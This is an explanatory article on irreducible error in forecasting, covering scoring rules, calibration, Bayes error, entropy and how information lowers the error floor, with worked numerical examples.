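# Irreducible error in forecasting: why a perfect score is out of reach

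## Forecasts, outcomes and how error is scored

Irreducible error is the error that remains in a forecast after the forecaster has made the best possible use of the information available. A weather service with every current measurement of the atmosphere still cannot be sure whether it will rain in a given town next Saturday, and a card player who knows which cards are in a shuffled deck cannot be sure which comes next. Irreducible error limits how much better methods can improve forecasts, and it also makes it harder to judge whether a forecaster is any good. Estimating it requires a way to score error, and the right score depends on the kind of forecast.

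### Point forecasts and probability forecasts

A point forecast gives a single answer, such as that a shop will sell 20 units tomorrow or that it will rain. A probability forecast assigns a probability to each possible outcome. For the weather, that could be 70% for rain and 30% for no rain. For the shop, it would be a probability for every sales figure from zero upwards.

Many decisions depend on the extra detail in a probabilistic forecast. *Choice under uncertainty*, a chapter in a textbook on demand forecasting, describes a baker who expects to sell 500 bagels a day, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 80. If the baker made exactly 500, they would run out on about half of all days. Because a bagel costs 10 cents to make and a missed sale loses $1.40 of profit, the best number to bake is about 618. Calculating that number requires knowing how much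 demand varies, which the point forecast of 500 doesn't show. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) argues more generally that forecasts should take the form of probabilities because they reduce uncertainty but seldom remove it.

A forecast's information set is everything the forecaster may use when making it. For tomorrow's rain, the set might contain this morning's satellite images and a century of local records, but not tomorrow's rain gauge reading. This limit can be hard to enforce. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) examined tests in which AI systems "forecast" events that had already happened, using search engines restricted to older pages. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 still returned results about American politics, although the date became associated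 with politics only in January 2021. Such results give the forecaster a different information set from the one available at the time, so a good score under these conditions is not evidence of foresight.

The base rate, the share of cases in which an event of a given kind happens, is often the first useful thing in an information set. If it rains on 3 days in 10, the base rate is 30%, and a forecaster who knows nothing else about the day should forecast a 30% chance of rain. Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, prove that adding information never worsens the expected score of the best available forecast, meaning one that uses the information correctly, and improves the score unless the forecast stays the same.

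### Scoring a single forecast

Take one forecast, a 70% chance of rain, and code the outcome as 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry.

Squared error is the difference between forecast and outcome, multiplied by itself. A shop that forecasts 20 sales and makes 23 has an error of 3 and a squared error of 9. For the rain forecast, the squared error is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not.

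Averaged over many questions, that squared difference is the Brier score. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed it for the US Weather Bureau, and it is, as Kolassa, in *The Brier score and its decomposition*, points out, simply the mean squared error of an outcome coded 0 or 1. Lower is better. A perfect record scores 0, and a forecaster who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. (Brier's own version added the squared differences for "rain" and "no rain" together, so the figures in the 1950 article are twice the modern ones.)

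Calculating the share of wrong answers requires turning each forecast into a yes or a no, so a forecast of 50% or more counts as "yes". A 70% forecast of rain then has an error of 0 if it rains and 1 if it does not.

Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, a 70% forecast of rain has a log loss of −log 0.7 = 0.36 if it rains and −log 0.3 = 1.20 if it stays dry.

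A bolder forecast of 99% shows where the scores part company:

| Score | 70%, rain | 70%, dry | 99%, rain | 99%, dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.0001 | 0.98 |
| Share of wrong answers | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Log loss | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

The Brier score cannot exceed 1, but log loss has no upper limit. Someone who gives zero probability to an event that then happens has an infinite log loss, and their average stays infinite however well they forecast afterwards. Anyone comparing published scores also has to check the sign, because some authors reverse it so that higher is better.

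### Proper scores

Brier worried that forecasters who know how they will be scored learn to state whatever scores well instead of what they believe. The remedy is a score that forecasters do best on by being honest. A score is proper if a forecaster minimises the expected score by stating the true probability, and strictly proper if stating any other probability gives a worse expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the term "proper" to Winkler and Murphy in 1968 and the idea at least as far back as Good in 1952.

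For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. Suppose it rains with probability *p* and the forecaster states *q*. The score is (1 − *q*)² with probability *p* and *q*² otherwise, so the expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p - 2pq + q^2$$
$$= (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

Only the first term depends on *q*, and it is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so a forecaster does best only by honestly reporting *p*.

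*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) gives a numerical example. A person who believes that an event has a 60% chance expects a score of 0.24 if they forecast 60% and 0.2425 if they forecast 65%. The difference, 0.0025, is 0.05 squared, as the formula requires. An error of 30 percentage points would add 0.09. Because small errors add so little to the expected score on any one question, it takes a long record to tell a very good forecaster from a slightly better one.

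The other term, *p*(1 − *p*), does not depend on the forecast. Log loss is also strictly proper, and its expected value splits in the same way. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (Catt, 2026) gives the two parts as an amount fixed by the information set and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when the two match.

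Some natural-looking scores are not strictly proper. Kolassa warns that using absolute distances instead of squared ones rewards extreme forecasts. If the true chance of rain is 70%, a forecast of 70% has an expected distance of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while a forecast of 100% has a lower one, 0.30. The share of wrong answers has a milder defect. It is proper, because an honest forecaster never loses by it, but not strictly proper. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that it depends only on which side of the threshold a forecast falls. With the threshold at 50%, forecasts of 51% and 99% get the same score. For yes-or-no questions, Paleka and colleagues would keep the share of wrong answers as a sanity check but never use it as the main measure.

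All this assumes a "true" probability, a notion the statistician Dawid viewed with suspicion in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). Defining the true chance of rain on a particular day would require a collection of days identical in all relevant respects, and forecasters might disagree about which days belong in it. The term is safest when it means the probability of rain given the information the forecaster may use.

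### Calibration

Calibration avoids this difficulty by comparing stated probabilities with how often events occur. A forecaster is well calibrated if, in the long run, about 30% of the events given a 30% chance occur, and likewise for every other percentage. Brier reported on 85 early rain forecasts that fell well short of this standard. When the stated chance of rain was 80% or more, it rained only half the time. In 1982, Dawid cited evidence that experienced weather forecasters were, on the whole, well calibrated.

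Calibration is useful, but a forecaster can achieve it while knowing almost nothing. In a town where it rains on 3 days in 10, someone who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated, yet the forecasts don't help anyone choose a day for a picnic. The Brier score also rewards forecasters for distinguishing wet days from dry ones. In Brier's worked example of ten forecasts, three of them for occasions when it rained, the forecaster scored about 0.095 in the modern form, where lower is better. Repeating 30% throughout would have scored 0.21.

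*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives an example in which rain falls on every odd day and never on an even one. One forecaster says 100% on odd days and 0% on even days, and another says 50% every day. In the long run both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25. A third forecaster who says 75% on odd days and 25% on even days would be badly calibrated, since it always rains on the "75%" days, but would score 0.0625, far better than the calibrated forecaster who says 50%.

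Foster and Hart explain the result by splitting the Brier score into two parts. The calibration part is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. The refinement part measures how mixed the outcomes are among days that received the same forecast. The 75/25 forecaster sorts the days perfectly by outcome but gives each group the wrong probability, which is easy to correct afterwards. The 50% forecaster puts every day in one group, so changing the probability cannot separate the outcomes. Refinement therefore reflects knowledge of the weather, whereas calibration can come from a mechanical procedure. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can guarantee calibration in the long run no matter what the weather does.

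Pursuing calibration alone can mislead. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals and 100 questions, each asking whether a particular cardinal will become pope. Giving everyone 1% is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed observer gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the rest. That observer looks worse on calibration, because 20% of the front-runners won rather than the forecast 10%, but has the lower Brier score, about 0.0085 against 0.0099.

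Calibration alone can also fail to identify the better forecaster when outcomes are numerical. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 rounds in which an expert knew the current state of an artificial atmosphere and a rival always issued the long-run distribution. A standard calibration check did not distinguish the two, although the variance of the rival's forecasts was twice that of the expert's. Gneiting and colleagues recommend making forecasts as sharp, or concentrated, as possible while keeping them calibrated.

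### The fair coin

How sharp a forecast can be depends on the question. A forecaster who knows that a coin is fair gives heads a 50% chance. The Brier score is then (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25 if the coin lands heads and (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25 if it lands tails, so it is 0.25 on every toss.

Any forecast other than 50% makes the expected score worse. By the formula above, the expected score is 0.25 + (*q* − 0.5)², which gives 0.26 for a stated 60% and 0.50 for certainty of heads. A person who always forecasts heads with full confidence has a one-in-eight chance of a perfect record after three tosses, but their average score drifts towards 0.50 as the tosses continue. The other scores have a similar limit, with a log loss of 0.69 on each toss for a 50% forecast and, in the long run, half of all yes-or-no calls wrong. The forecaster who says 50% has made no mistake and has used all the available information,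 but cannot get an expected score below 0.25.

Yet the forecaster who said 50% every day while the rain strictly alternated also scores 0.25, despite missing an obvious pattern. Calibration does not separate the two cases, since both records are perfectly calibrated. Nor does the check in the forum post *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, which compares a forecaster's actual Brier score with the score implied by the forecaster's own probabilities, because both forecasters expect 0.25 and get it. Kolassa's further breakdown of the Brier score includes a term called uncertainty, which he reads as the overall difficulty of the prediction task. This term depends only on the base rate, so it too is 0.25 for both the coin and the alternating rain.

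Gneiting and Raftery warn that comparing scores from different sets of forecasts confuses the forecasters' skill with the predictability of the events, since weather is more predictable in some places and seasons than in others. Giving two forecasters identical questions shows which of them did better, but not how much better a forecaster could have done. A forecaster who barely improves on the base rate may have a poor method or, as Catt points out, information that contains nothing useful for prediction. In the alternating town, one person who notices the pattern shows that better forecasts were possible. With elections, epidemics or next month's sales, nobody can be sure whether there is a pattern to find, so we can't tell from a mediocre score whether the forecaster was bad or the question was hard.

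## What irreducible error is and why it is above zero

The coin and the alternating rain differ in how much a better forecaster could improve the forecasts, and irreducible error measures that difference.

### The definition

Irreducible error, or the error floor, is the minimum expected loss over all forecasts that use a given information set:

$$L^*(\mathcal{I}) = \min_{f}\ \mathbb{E}\,[\,S(f(\mathcal{I}),\,Y)\,]$$

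Here *Y* is the outcome, $\mathcal{I}$ is the information set, *f* is any rule that turns the information into a forecast, and *S* is the score, with lower values better. $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value, the average over everything that could happen, weighted by probability. The rule *f* can be a neural network, a committee of experts or a formula nobody has yet found, as long as it uses nothing outside $\mathcal{I}$. The irreducible error depends on both the score and the information set, so a phrase like "the irreducible error of election forecasts" means little until someone specifies both.

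Fissler and Holzmann (2022), in *Measurability of functionals and of ideal point forecasts*, define the ideal forecast as the probability distribution of the outcome given the information set. For a single number, the ideal point forecast is the matching summary of that distribution, such as the mean for squared error, or a high quantile for a baker who loses more by running out than by baking too much. Holzmann and Eulert prove that no other forecast made from the same information has a lower expected score, so the ideal forecast's expected score is the floor. In practice nobody knows the ideal forecast exactly, so real forecasts have somewhat worse expected scores.

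### The floor under three scores

**Squared error.** Let *m* be the mean of the outcome given the information. For any forecast *f*,

$$\mathbb{E}[(Y-f)^2 \mid \mathcal{I}] = \operatorname{Var}(Y \mid \mathcal{I}) + (m-f)^2$$

The vertical bar means "given". Var(*Y* | $\mathcal{I}$) is the conditional variance, the average squared distance between the outcome and *m* among cases with the same information. Forecasting *m* removes the last term, so the floor is the expected conditional variance, $\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid \mathcal{I})]$.

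Suppose a shopkeeper forecasts daily sales knowing only the day of the week, and sales have a standard deviation of 4 on each of the five weekdays and 6 on Saturdays and Sundays. The lowest mean squared error the shopkeeper can expect is the average of the daily variances, (5 × 16 + 2 × 36)/7, or about 21.7. Forecasting the correct average for each day achieves this, while always forecasting 2 units too many adds 2² = 4, raising the error to about 25.7.

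For a yes-or-no question with true probability *p*, the conditional variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which is also the expected Brier score of a forecaster who reports *p*. It peaks at 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 and falls to zero when *p* is 0 or 1. The lowest expected Brier score for a set of questions is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over those questions.

Suppose forecasts are scored by the share of wrong answers. If the probability of "yes" is *p*, a forecaster who answers "yes" is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, and one who answers "no" is wrong with probability *p*. The best anyone can do is pick the likelier answer and be wrong with the smaller of these probabilities, min(*p*, 1 − *p*). The lowest expected share of wrong answers is therefore the average of this value across questions, $\mathbb{E}[\min(p, 1-p)]$. This is usually called the Bayes error, which *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification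 Error with Soft Labels and Calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) defines as the lowest error rate of any classifier, meaning any rule that assigns items to categories.

**Log loss.** Let *p<sub>k</sub>* be the true probability of outcome *k* given the information, and *q<sub>k</sub>* the probability the forecaster states. The expected log loss is

$$-\sum_k p_k \log q_k = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k + \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

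where Σ means adding up over all possible outcomes. The first term on the right is the entropy of the true distribution, a measure of how spread out it is. Averaged over everything the information might turn out to be, it becomes the conditional entropy, *H*(*Y* | $\mathcal{I}$), and that is the floor. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss from stating the wrong probabilities.

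With logarithms to base 2, log loss comes in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a yes-or-no question with a true probability of 95% has 0.29 bits. (To convert a figure in natural logarithms to bits, divide it by 0.693.)

All strictly proper scores follow this pattern. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, splits the expected score into a generalised entropy, which is the lowest expected score any forecast can get, and a divergence, which is zero only when the forecast gives the true probabilities. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) notes that the divergence can also be zero for other forecasts if the score is not strictly proper, such as the share of wrong answers.

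### One hundred questions

A forecaster faces 100 yes-or-no questions. Given all the information the forecaster may use, the true probability of "yes" is 50% for 40 of them (for example, coin tosses), 80% for another 40 (football matches with a clear favourite) and 95% for the other 20 (elections in safe seats). An ideal forecaster, who states exactly these probabilities, can expect the following scores.

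| Questions | True probability | Brier score | Share of wrong answers | Log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.000 |
| 40 | 80% | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.722 |
| 20 | 95% | 0.0475 | 0.05 | 0.286 |
| Average over all 100 | | 0.1735 | 0.29 | 0.746 |

The bottom row shows the lowest score a forecaster can expect on average. For the Brier score, this is (40 × 0.25 + 40 × 0.16 + 20 × 0.0475)/100 = 0.1735. More than half of that comes from the coin tosses, for which the best possible forecast is 50%.

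Other forecasters facing the same questions can expect these scores:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Share of wrong answers | Log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal: 50%, 80%, 95% | 0.1735 | 0.29 | 0.746 |
| Overconfident: 50%, 90%, 99% | 0.1778 | 0.29 | 0.784 |
| Base rate: 71% every time | 0.2059 | 0.29 | 0.869 |
| Certain: 100% every time | 0.29 | 0.29 | infinite |

All four have the same share of wrong answers. The true probability is never below 50%, so "yes" is always the best answer (tied with "no" on the coin tosses), and a person who says "yes" without reading the questions does as well by this measure as the ideal forecaster. The ideal forecaster's extra knowledge does improve its Brier score and log loss. Overconfidence adds only 0.0043 to the Brier score and 0.038 bits to the log loss.

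### Why zero is out of reach

The argument that no forecaster can expect a perfect score has four steps.

1. A forecast gets a Brier score or log loss of zero only if it gives 100% to what then happens.
2. On at least some questions, the information leaves more than one outcome possible.
3. The forecaster has to commit before the outcome is known, and cannot give 100% to two different outcomes.
4. So at least one of the possible outcomes brings a loss above zero. That outcome has some chance of happening and no outcome brings a negative loss, so the expected loss is above zero.

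This holds for every forecast, including the ideal one, so the irreducible error is above zero. The same argument applies to the share of wrong answers, with "picks" in place of "gives 100% to".

The argument for a floor above zero depends on only one claim about the world, that the information leaves more than one outcome possible. The rest follows from how the scores work and what a forecast is. The claim is false in the town where rain strictly alternates, because the date determines whether it rains, so the floor there is zero. The claim is true wherever relevant facts are hidden or the process is noisy, but the floor can still be tiny. If 99 questions out of 100 were certain and the last had a 99% chance of "yes", the Brier floor would be about 0.0001.

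Much of the confusion about perfect scores arises because "perfect" has two senses. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, uses it in the ordinary sense, for the score of zero a forecaster gets by saying 100% before every event that happens and 0% before every event that doesn't. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, uses it for a medical model that states each patient's true risk. If a patient has a 20% risk of returning to hospital within 30 days, such a model says 20% and scores 0.64 if the patient returns and 0.04 if not.

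Hoessly proves that such a model can never score exactly zero, whatever the outcomes, if at least one patient's risk is strictly between 0% and 100%. In the 100-question example, the ideal forecaster would score 0.1165 even if all 100 answers were "yes". Hoessly considers an observed score of zero more likely to indicate an error or overfitting, where a model fits random quirks in its own data, than a perfect model.

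### Luck and scores below the floor

The floor is a limit on the expected score, and the score on a particular set of questions can be lower. When the true probability is *p*, the ideal forecaster's Brier score on a question is either (1 − *p*)² or *p*², and its variance works out as *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − 2*p*)². That is zero for a coin toss, which scores 0.25 either way, 0.0576 for an 80% question and 0.0385 for a 95% question. If the 100 outcomes are independent, the average score has a standard deviation of

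$$\frac{\sqrt{40 \times 0.0576 + 20 \times 0.0385}}{100} \approx 0.018.$$

The ideal forecaster therefore scores between about 0.14 and 0.21 in most runs of 100 questions, and below the floor of 0.1735 in about half of all runs. The standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so with 10,000 questions in the same proportions it would be about 0.002.

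A forecaster who answers every question with certainty can get a perfect score over a short run, and a large group of such forecasters is much more likely to include someone who does. Suppose 16 of them enter a contest with ten questions in the same proportions: four coin tosses, four at 80% and two at 95%. All of them answer "yes" on the six easier questions, and each picks a different one of the 16 ways the four coins could land. There is a 37% chance that one of them finishes with a perfect score. The winner's record is very weak evidence of skill, because each of them has the same expected Brier score of 0.29.

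Hoessly simulated the same problem with true probabilities spread evenly between 0% and 100%. With 300 cases per run, the ideal forecaster's median score was 0.167, and 95% of runs fell between 0.144 and 0.190. A forecaster whose probabilities were off by random amounts of up to 20 percentage points had a median score of 0.179, with 95% of runs between 0.156 and 0.203. The ranges overlap so much that a score of 0.17 could easily come from either forecaster. Scoring both on the same cases removes some of the luck, but small samples are common. Hoessly cites a review of clinical prediction models in which a quarter of the samples had about 350 cases or fewer.

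### Bias, variance and noise

People who build forecasting models often divide expected squared error into bias, variance and noise. Of these, only the noise is irreducible.

Imagine fitting the same kind of model many times, each time to a fresh sample of past data. For a given set of inputs, the fitted models would make somewhat different forecasts. Write $\hat f$ for the forecast of one fitted model and $\bar f$ for the average over all of them. If the new outcome is independent of the data used for fitting, the expected squared error is

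$$\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid \mathcal{I})}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{(m-\bar f)^2}_{\text{bias squared}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(\hat f)}_{\text{variance}}$$

Bias is how far the models' average forecast is from the right answer. Variance is how much the models' forecasts differ because they were fitted to different samples. Suppose the true chance of rain is 80%, and half of the fitted models forecast 60% while the other half forecast 80%. The average forecast is 70%, so the squared bias is 0.1² = 0.01. Each model is 10 points from that average, so the variance is also 0.01. The noise is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the sum of all three is 0.18.

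A more flexible model can reduce the bias, and more past data can reduce the variance. These changes would bring the error down from 0.18 towards 0.16, but not below it.

"Noise" is a slightly misleading name, because the term covers everything the inputs don't determine, including facts that someone else may know. Adding a useful input, such as air pressure, would lower the noise. But it might also make the forecasts worse, since a model with more inputs and the same amount of data often has a higher variance. Holzmann and Eulert's result that more information never makes a forecast worse applies to ideal forecasts and doesn't guarantee the same for fitted ones.

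### Murphy's "uncertainty" term

A standard breakdown of the Brier score contains a term that sounds just like the floor. Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, divided the score into three parts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability and resolution are calculated by grouping the questions by the probability the forecaster stated. Reliability is the same as Foster and Hart's calibration part, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall base rate, $\bar o$. High resolution means the forecaster separated likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is $\bar o(1-\bar o)$.

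This last term is the score of a person who states the base rate every time. Murphy described it as measuring "the uncertainty inherent in the events", which is easy to misread as the part no forecaster could remove. In the 100-question example, the base rate is 71%, so the uncertainty term is 0.71 × 0.29 = 0.2059. The ideal forecaster has perfect reliability (zero) and a resolution of 0.0324, so their score is 0.2059 − 0.0324 = 0.1735.

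The fair coin and the alternating rain both have an uncertainty term of 0.25, but the irreducible error is 0.25 for the coin and zero for the rain.

Siegert's analysis of real forecasts shows that the size of the uncertainty term also depends on the benchmark. A US climate model forecast average European summer temperatures for 1983 to 2009, with each forecast starting in spring. Siegert scored the forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score to numerical outcomes and is in degrees here. The uncertainty term was about 0.22 degrees when the benchmark was the long-run distribution of temperatures, and 0.18 when it was a simple forecast based on the previous summer. The climate model scored 0.138, below both, so neither figure can be the lowest achievable score.

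The floor can also be very close to the uncertainty term. Hoessly fitted models of osteoporosis and smoking to US health survey data and treated the models' estimates as the true risks in a simulation. About 7% of people had osteoporosis, and even forecasting each person's exact risk improved the Brier score by only about 0.01 over forecasting the base rate. For smoking, the improvement was about 0.026. A medical model that barely improves on the base rate may therefore be close to the best possible.

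Murphy's breakdown can still show what kind of problem a forecaster has. Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, applied a general version to professional forecasters' predictions of US inflation and growth. The predictions were much less accurate for the next quarter than for the current one. Pohle found no sign of miscalibration and traced the drop in accuracy to a loss of resolution. The forecasters still clearly beat a standard statistical benchmark, which Pohle takes as a hint that the problem is inherently hard, but resolution would also be low if useful information existed and the forecasters failed to use it.

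### What information is worth

Under log loss, the gap between the base rate and the floor has an exact meaning. A person who always states the base rate expects a log loss of *H*(*Y*), the entropy of the outcome before anyone looks at the information. The ideal forecaster expects *H*(*Y* | $\mathcal{I}$). The difference is the mutual information between the outcome and the information set:

$$I(Y;\mathcal{I}) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid \mathcal{I})$$

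Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Since no forecast can have an expected loss below *H*(*Y* | $\mathcal{I}$), mutual information is the largest expected improvement on the base rate that any method can achieve. Catt credits this identity to the climate scientist Timothy DelSole and calls the quantity forecastability.

For the 100 questions, the available gain is 0.869 − 0.746 = 0.123 bits per question. The overconfident forecaster gains 0.085 bits, or 69% of that. Catt calls this share the exploitation ratio.

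Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, put the same quantity in terms of money. Kelly showed that when a gambler gets private information about events on which a bookmaker offers fair odds, the fastest rate at which the gambler's money can grow equals the rate at which the information arrives. If a bookmaker knows only the 71% base rate and sets the odds to match, a gambler with the ideal forecaster's probabilities could increase their money by about 9% per question in the long run (2 to the power 0.123 is 1.09). If the gambler also knew only the base rate, their best growth rate would be zero.

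Mutual information is zero when the outcome is independent of everything in the information set. DelSole and Tippett (2017), in *Predictability in a changing climate*, use independence to define "unpredictable". They point out that 50% heads is a perfectly good forecast of a coin toss. The toss is unpredictable because nothing the forecaster normally observes beforehand would change that forecast.

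Bröcker's split into an irreducible part and an avoidable part is exact for every strictly proper score, not only for log loss, as Catt describes it. In the 100-question example, the largest possible gain in Brier score is exactly 0.0324. Log loss is special because its largest possible gain equals the mutual information, which is 0.123 bits in the example. The same information brings no gain when forecasts are scored by the share of wrong answers.

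A more complex model cannot lower the minimum expected loss. Catt (2026) notes in *On the Limits of Prediction* that the choice of model affects only the Kullback–Leibler term, while the conditional entropy depends on the data and the information set. A better model could reduce the overconfident forecaster's expected loss from 0.784 bits to 0.746, but extra computing power could not reduce it further with the same information.

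Catt's examples of time series show how much the possible gain can vary. In one, each value is 0.3 times the previous value plus new random noise. Any method can gain at most 0.07 bits over the long-run distribution one step ahead and less than 0.01 bits two steps ahead, so a sophisticated two-step model would be wasted effort. If the multiplier is 0.95, Catt's formula gives 1.7 bits one step ahead and still 0.3 bits ten steps ahead. A more distant month can also be easier to forecast than a nearer one. In a monthly series with a strong yearly cycle, a forecaster who sees only the current month's value can gain about 0.2 bits for next month, almost nothing for six months ahead and about 0.7 bits for the same month next year.

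Processing the information cannot lower the floor, and careless processing can raise it. If someone sorted the 100 questions into "coin tosses" and "others" and gave the forecaster only those labels, the forecaster could no longer tell the 80% questions from the 95% ones. The best forecast for each of the 60 "others" would be 85%, and the Brier floor would rise from 0.1735 to 0.1765.

Lowering the minimum possible error requires new information relevant to the outcome. DelSole and Tippett give hurricanes as an example. Before weather satellites, many hurricanes went unobserved over the ocean, so forecasters had difficulty predicting where they would reach land. Satellite images let forecasters identify and track those storms and predict their landfall with some skill.

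## How hidden information and random noise set the floor

Before satellites, forecasters missed some hurricanes that already existed because they couldn't see them. Other events are uncertain because they depend on something that hasn't happened yet, such as a coin toss. Hidden facts and this kind of random noise both raise the irreducible error, and most real forecasts involve some of each. The examples below cover hidden facts alone, then noise alone, then both together.

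### A settled outcome with a floor above zero

Suppose an official decided this morning whether to sign an order, and the government will announce the decision tomorrow. An outsider who has followed the matter thinks there is a 70% chance that the official signed. Assume this forecast is ideal, meaning that the official has signed in 70% of the cases that look the same to the outsider. The outsider's Brier floor is then 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The official knows the answer and can score zero.

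By now the order is no longer random. The outsider's floor is still above zero because they can't tell whether the order has been signed, so they have to make the same forecast either way. This is partial observability, which means that a forecaster sees only part of the state that determines the outcome, or sees it with error. Chess players can see the whole board, but in most card games each player sees only their own hand and the cards on the table. A player who has chosen their next card can predict it perfectly, while their opponents cannot.

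Now suppose a clerk tells the outsider what the official did, and the clerk is right 90% of the time, whether or not the official signed. The clerk will say "signed" with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. The official really did sign in 0.63 of that 0.66, so the outsider should raise the forecast to 0.63/0.66, or 95.5%. If the clerk says "not signed", which has a probability of 0.34, the forecast should fall to 0.07/0.34, or 20.6%. The expected Brier score is then

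$$0.66 \times 0.955 \times 0.045 + 0.34 \times 0.206 \times 0.794 \approx 0.084.$$

A second clerk who is equally accurate, and whose mistakes are independent of the first clerk's, would lower the floor further:

| Information | Brier floor | Share of wrong answers | Log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider alone | 0.210 | 0.300 | 0.881 |
| One clerk | 0.084 | 0.100 | 0.425 |
| Two independent clerks | 0.048 | 0.064 | 0.232 |
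| The official | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The official made one decision, and it is the same decision in every row. Only the forecaster's information changes.

### Why extra information never raises the floor

A forecaster who receives extra information can always ignore it and forecast as before, so the information cannot raise the lowest expected error they can achieve. This holds for any score.

For squared error, it is also possible to calculate how much the floor falls. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the original information set and $\mathcal{G}$ a larger one that contains it, and let $m_F$ and $m_G$ be the mean of the outcome given each. Split the error of the less informed forecaster into two pieces:

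$$Y - m_F = (Y - m_G) + (m_G - m_F)$$

Squaring the right-hand side gives the square of each piece plus twice their product. The product averages zero, because once the forecaster knows $\mathcal{G}$, the second piece is a fixed number and the first averages zero. That leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid \mathcal{F})] = \mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid \mathcal{G})] + \mathbb{E}[(m_G - m_F)^2].$$

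This is a form of the law of total variance. The left-hand side is the old floor, and the first term on the right is the new one. The last term is the average squared change in the ideal forecast, which equals the fall in the floor. It can't be negative, so the new floor can't be above the old one. With one clerk, the fall is 0.66 × (0.955 − 0.7)² + 0.34 × (0.206 − 0.7)² ≈ 0.126, the difference between 0.210 and 0.084.

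Holzmann and Eulert consider a forecaster who gives full probabilities and is graded with a strictly proper score. They show that extra information does not help this forecaster when the outcome is independent of that information, given what the forecaster already knows. For example, if a second clerk merely repeats what the first one said, the floor stays at 0.084.

Information can also improve one kind of forecast and leave another unchanged. Holzmann and Eulert construct a case in which a coin toss decides whether an outcome comes from a narrow distribution or a wide one. The two distributions share a chosen quantile, such as the value that losses stay below 99% of the time. Learning the result would not help a risk manager who reports only that quantile, but it would help one who reports the whole distribution.

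The guarantee is about averages, and a particular piece of news can leave a forecaster less certain than before. Suppose the outsider had started at 95% and the clerk then said "not signed". The forecast should drop to 68%, and the expected Brier score rises from 0.0475 to 0.218. But the clerk would say this only 14% of the time, and the expected score averaged over both possible messages is 0.036, so the floor still falls. Even after hearing "not signed", the outsider does better by moving to 68%, since staying at 95% would now have an expected score of 0.29.

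How much a fact improves a forecast depends on what else the forecaster knows. Martínez-Sánchez and Lozano-Durán (2025), in *Cause-and-effect approach to turbulence forecasting*, built an artificial system in which the next value of one variable is the sine of the product of two others, plus a tiny amount of noise. Knowing only one of the two barely helps, because the other could be positive or negative. Knowing both makes accurate forecasts possible. In a second system the two variables were identical, so knowing one was as useful as knowing both.

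They then simulated turbulent flow through a channel and trained neural networks to predict the friction on the wall a short time ahead. A network given the speed of the fluid close to the wall had a relative squared error of 0.21. The speed in the middle of the channel was of some use on its own, giving an error of 0.83, but adding it to the measurements near the wall left the error at 0.21. These are the errors of particular networks, so the floors could be lower. The simulation solves the equations of fluid motion directly, without random shocks, so any floor comes from the parts of the flow that the networks were not given.

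### Summarising and discarding data

Forecasters rarely use raw data. They round it, average it, drop old records or reduce a long document to a few numbers. Let *T*($\mathcal{I}$) be any such summary of the information set $\mathcal{I}$. Someone who has $\mathcal{I}$ can compute *T*($\mathcal{I}$) and make any forecast based on it. The error floor for the summary therefore cannot be lower than the floor for the full data.

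In information theory this is the data processing inequality. Because *T* contains nothing beyond what is in $\mathcal{I}$, the mutual information between the outcome and the full data splits into two parts:

$$I(Y;\mathcal{I}) = I(Y;T) + I(Y;\mathcal{I} \mid T)$$

The last term is the information about the outcome that is in the full data but not in the summary. It can't be negative, so *I*(*Y*;*T*) is at most *I*(*Y*;$\mathcal{I}$).

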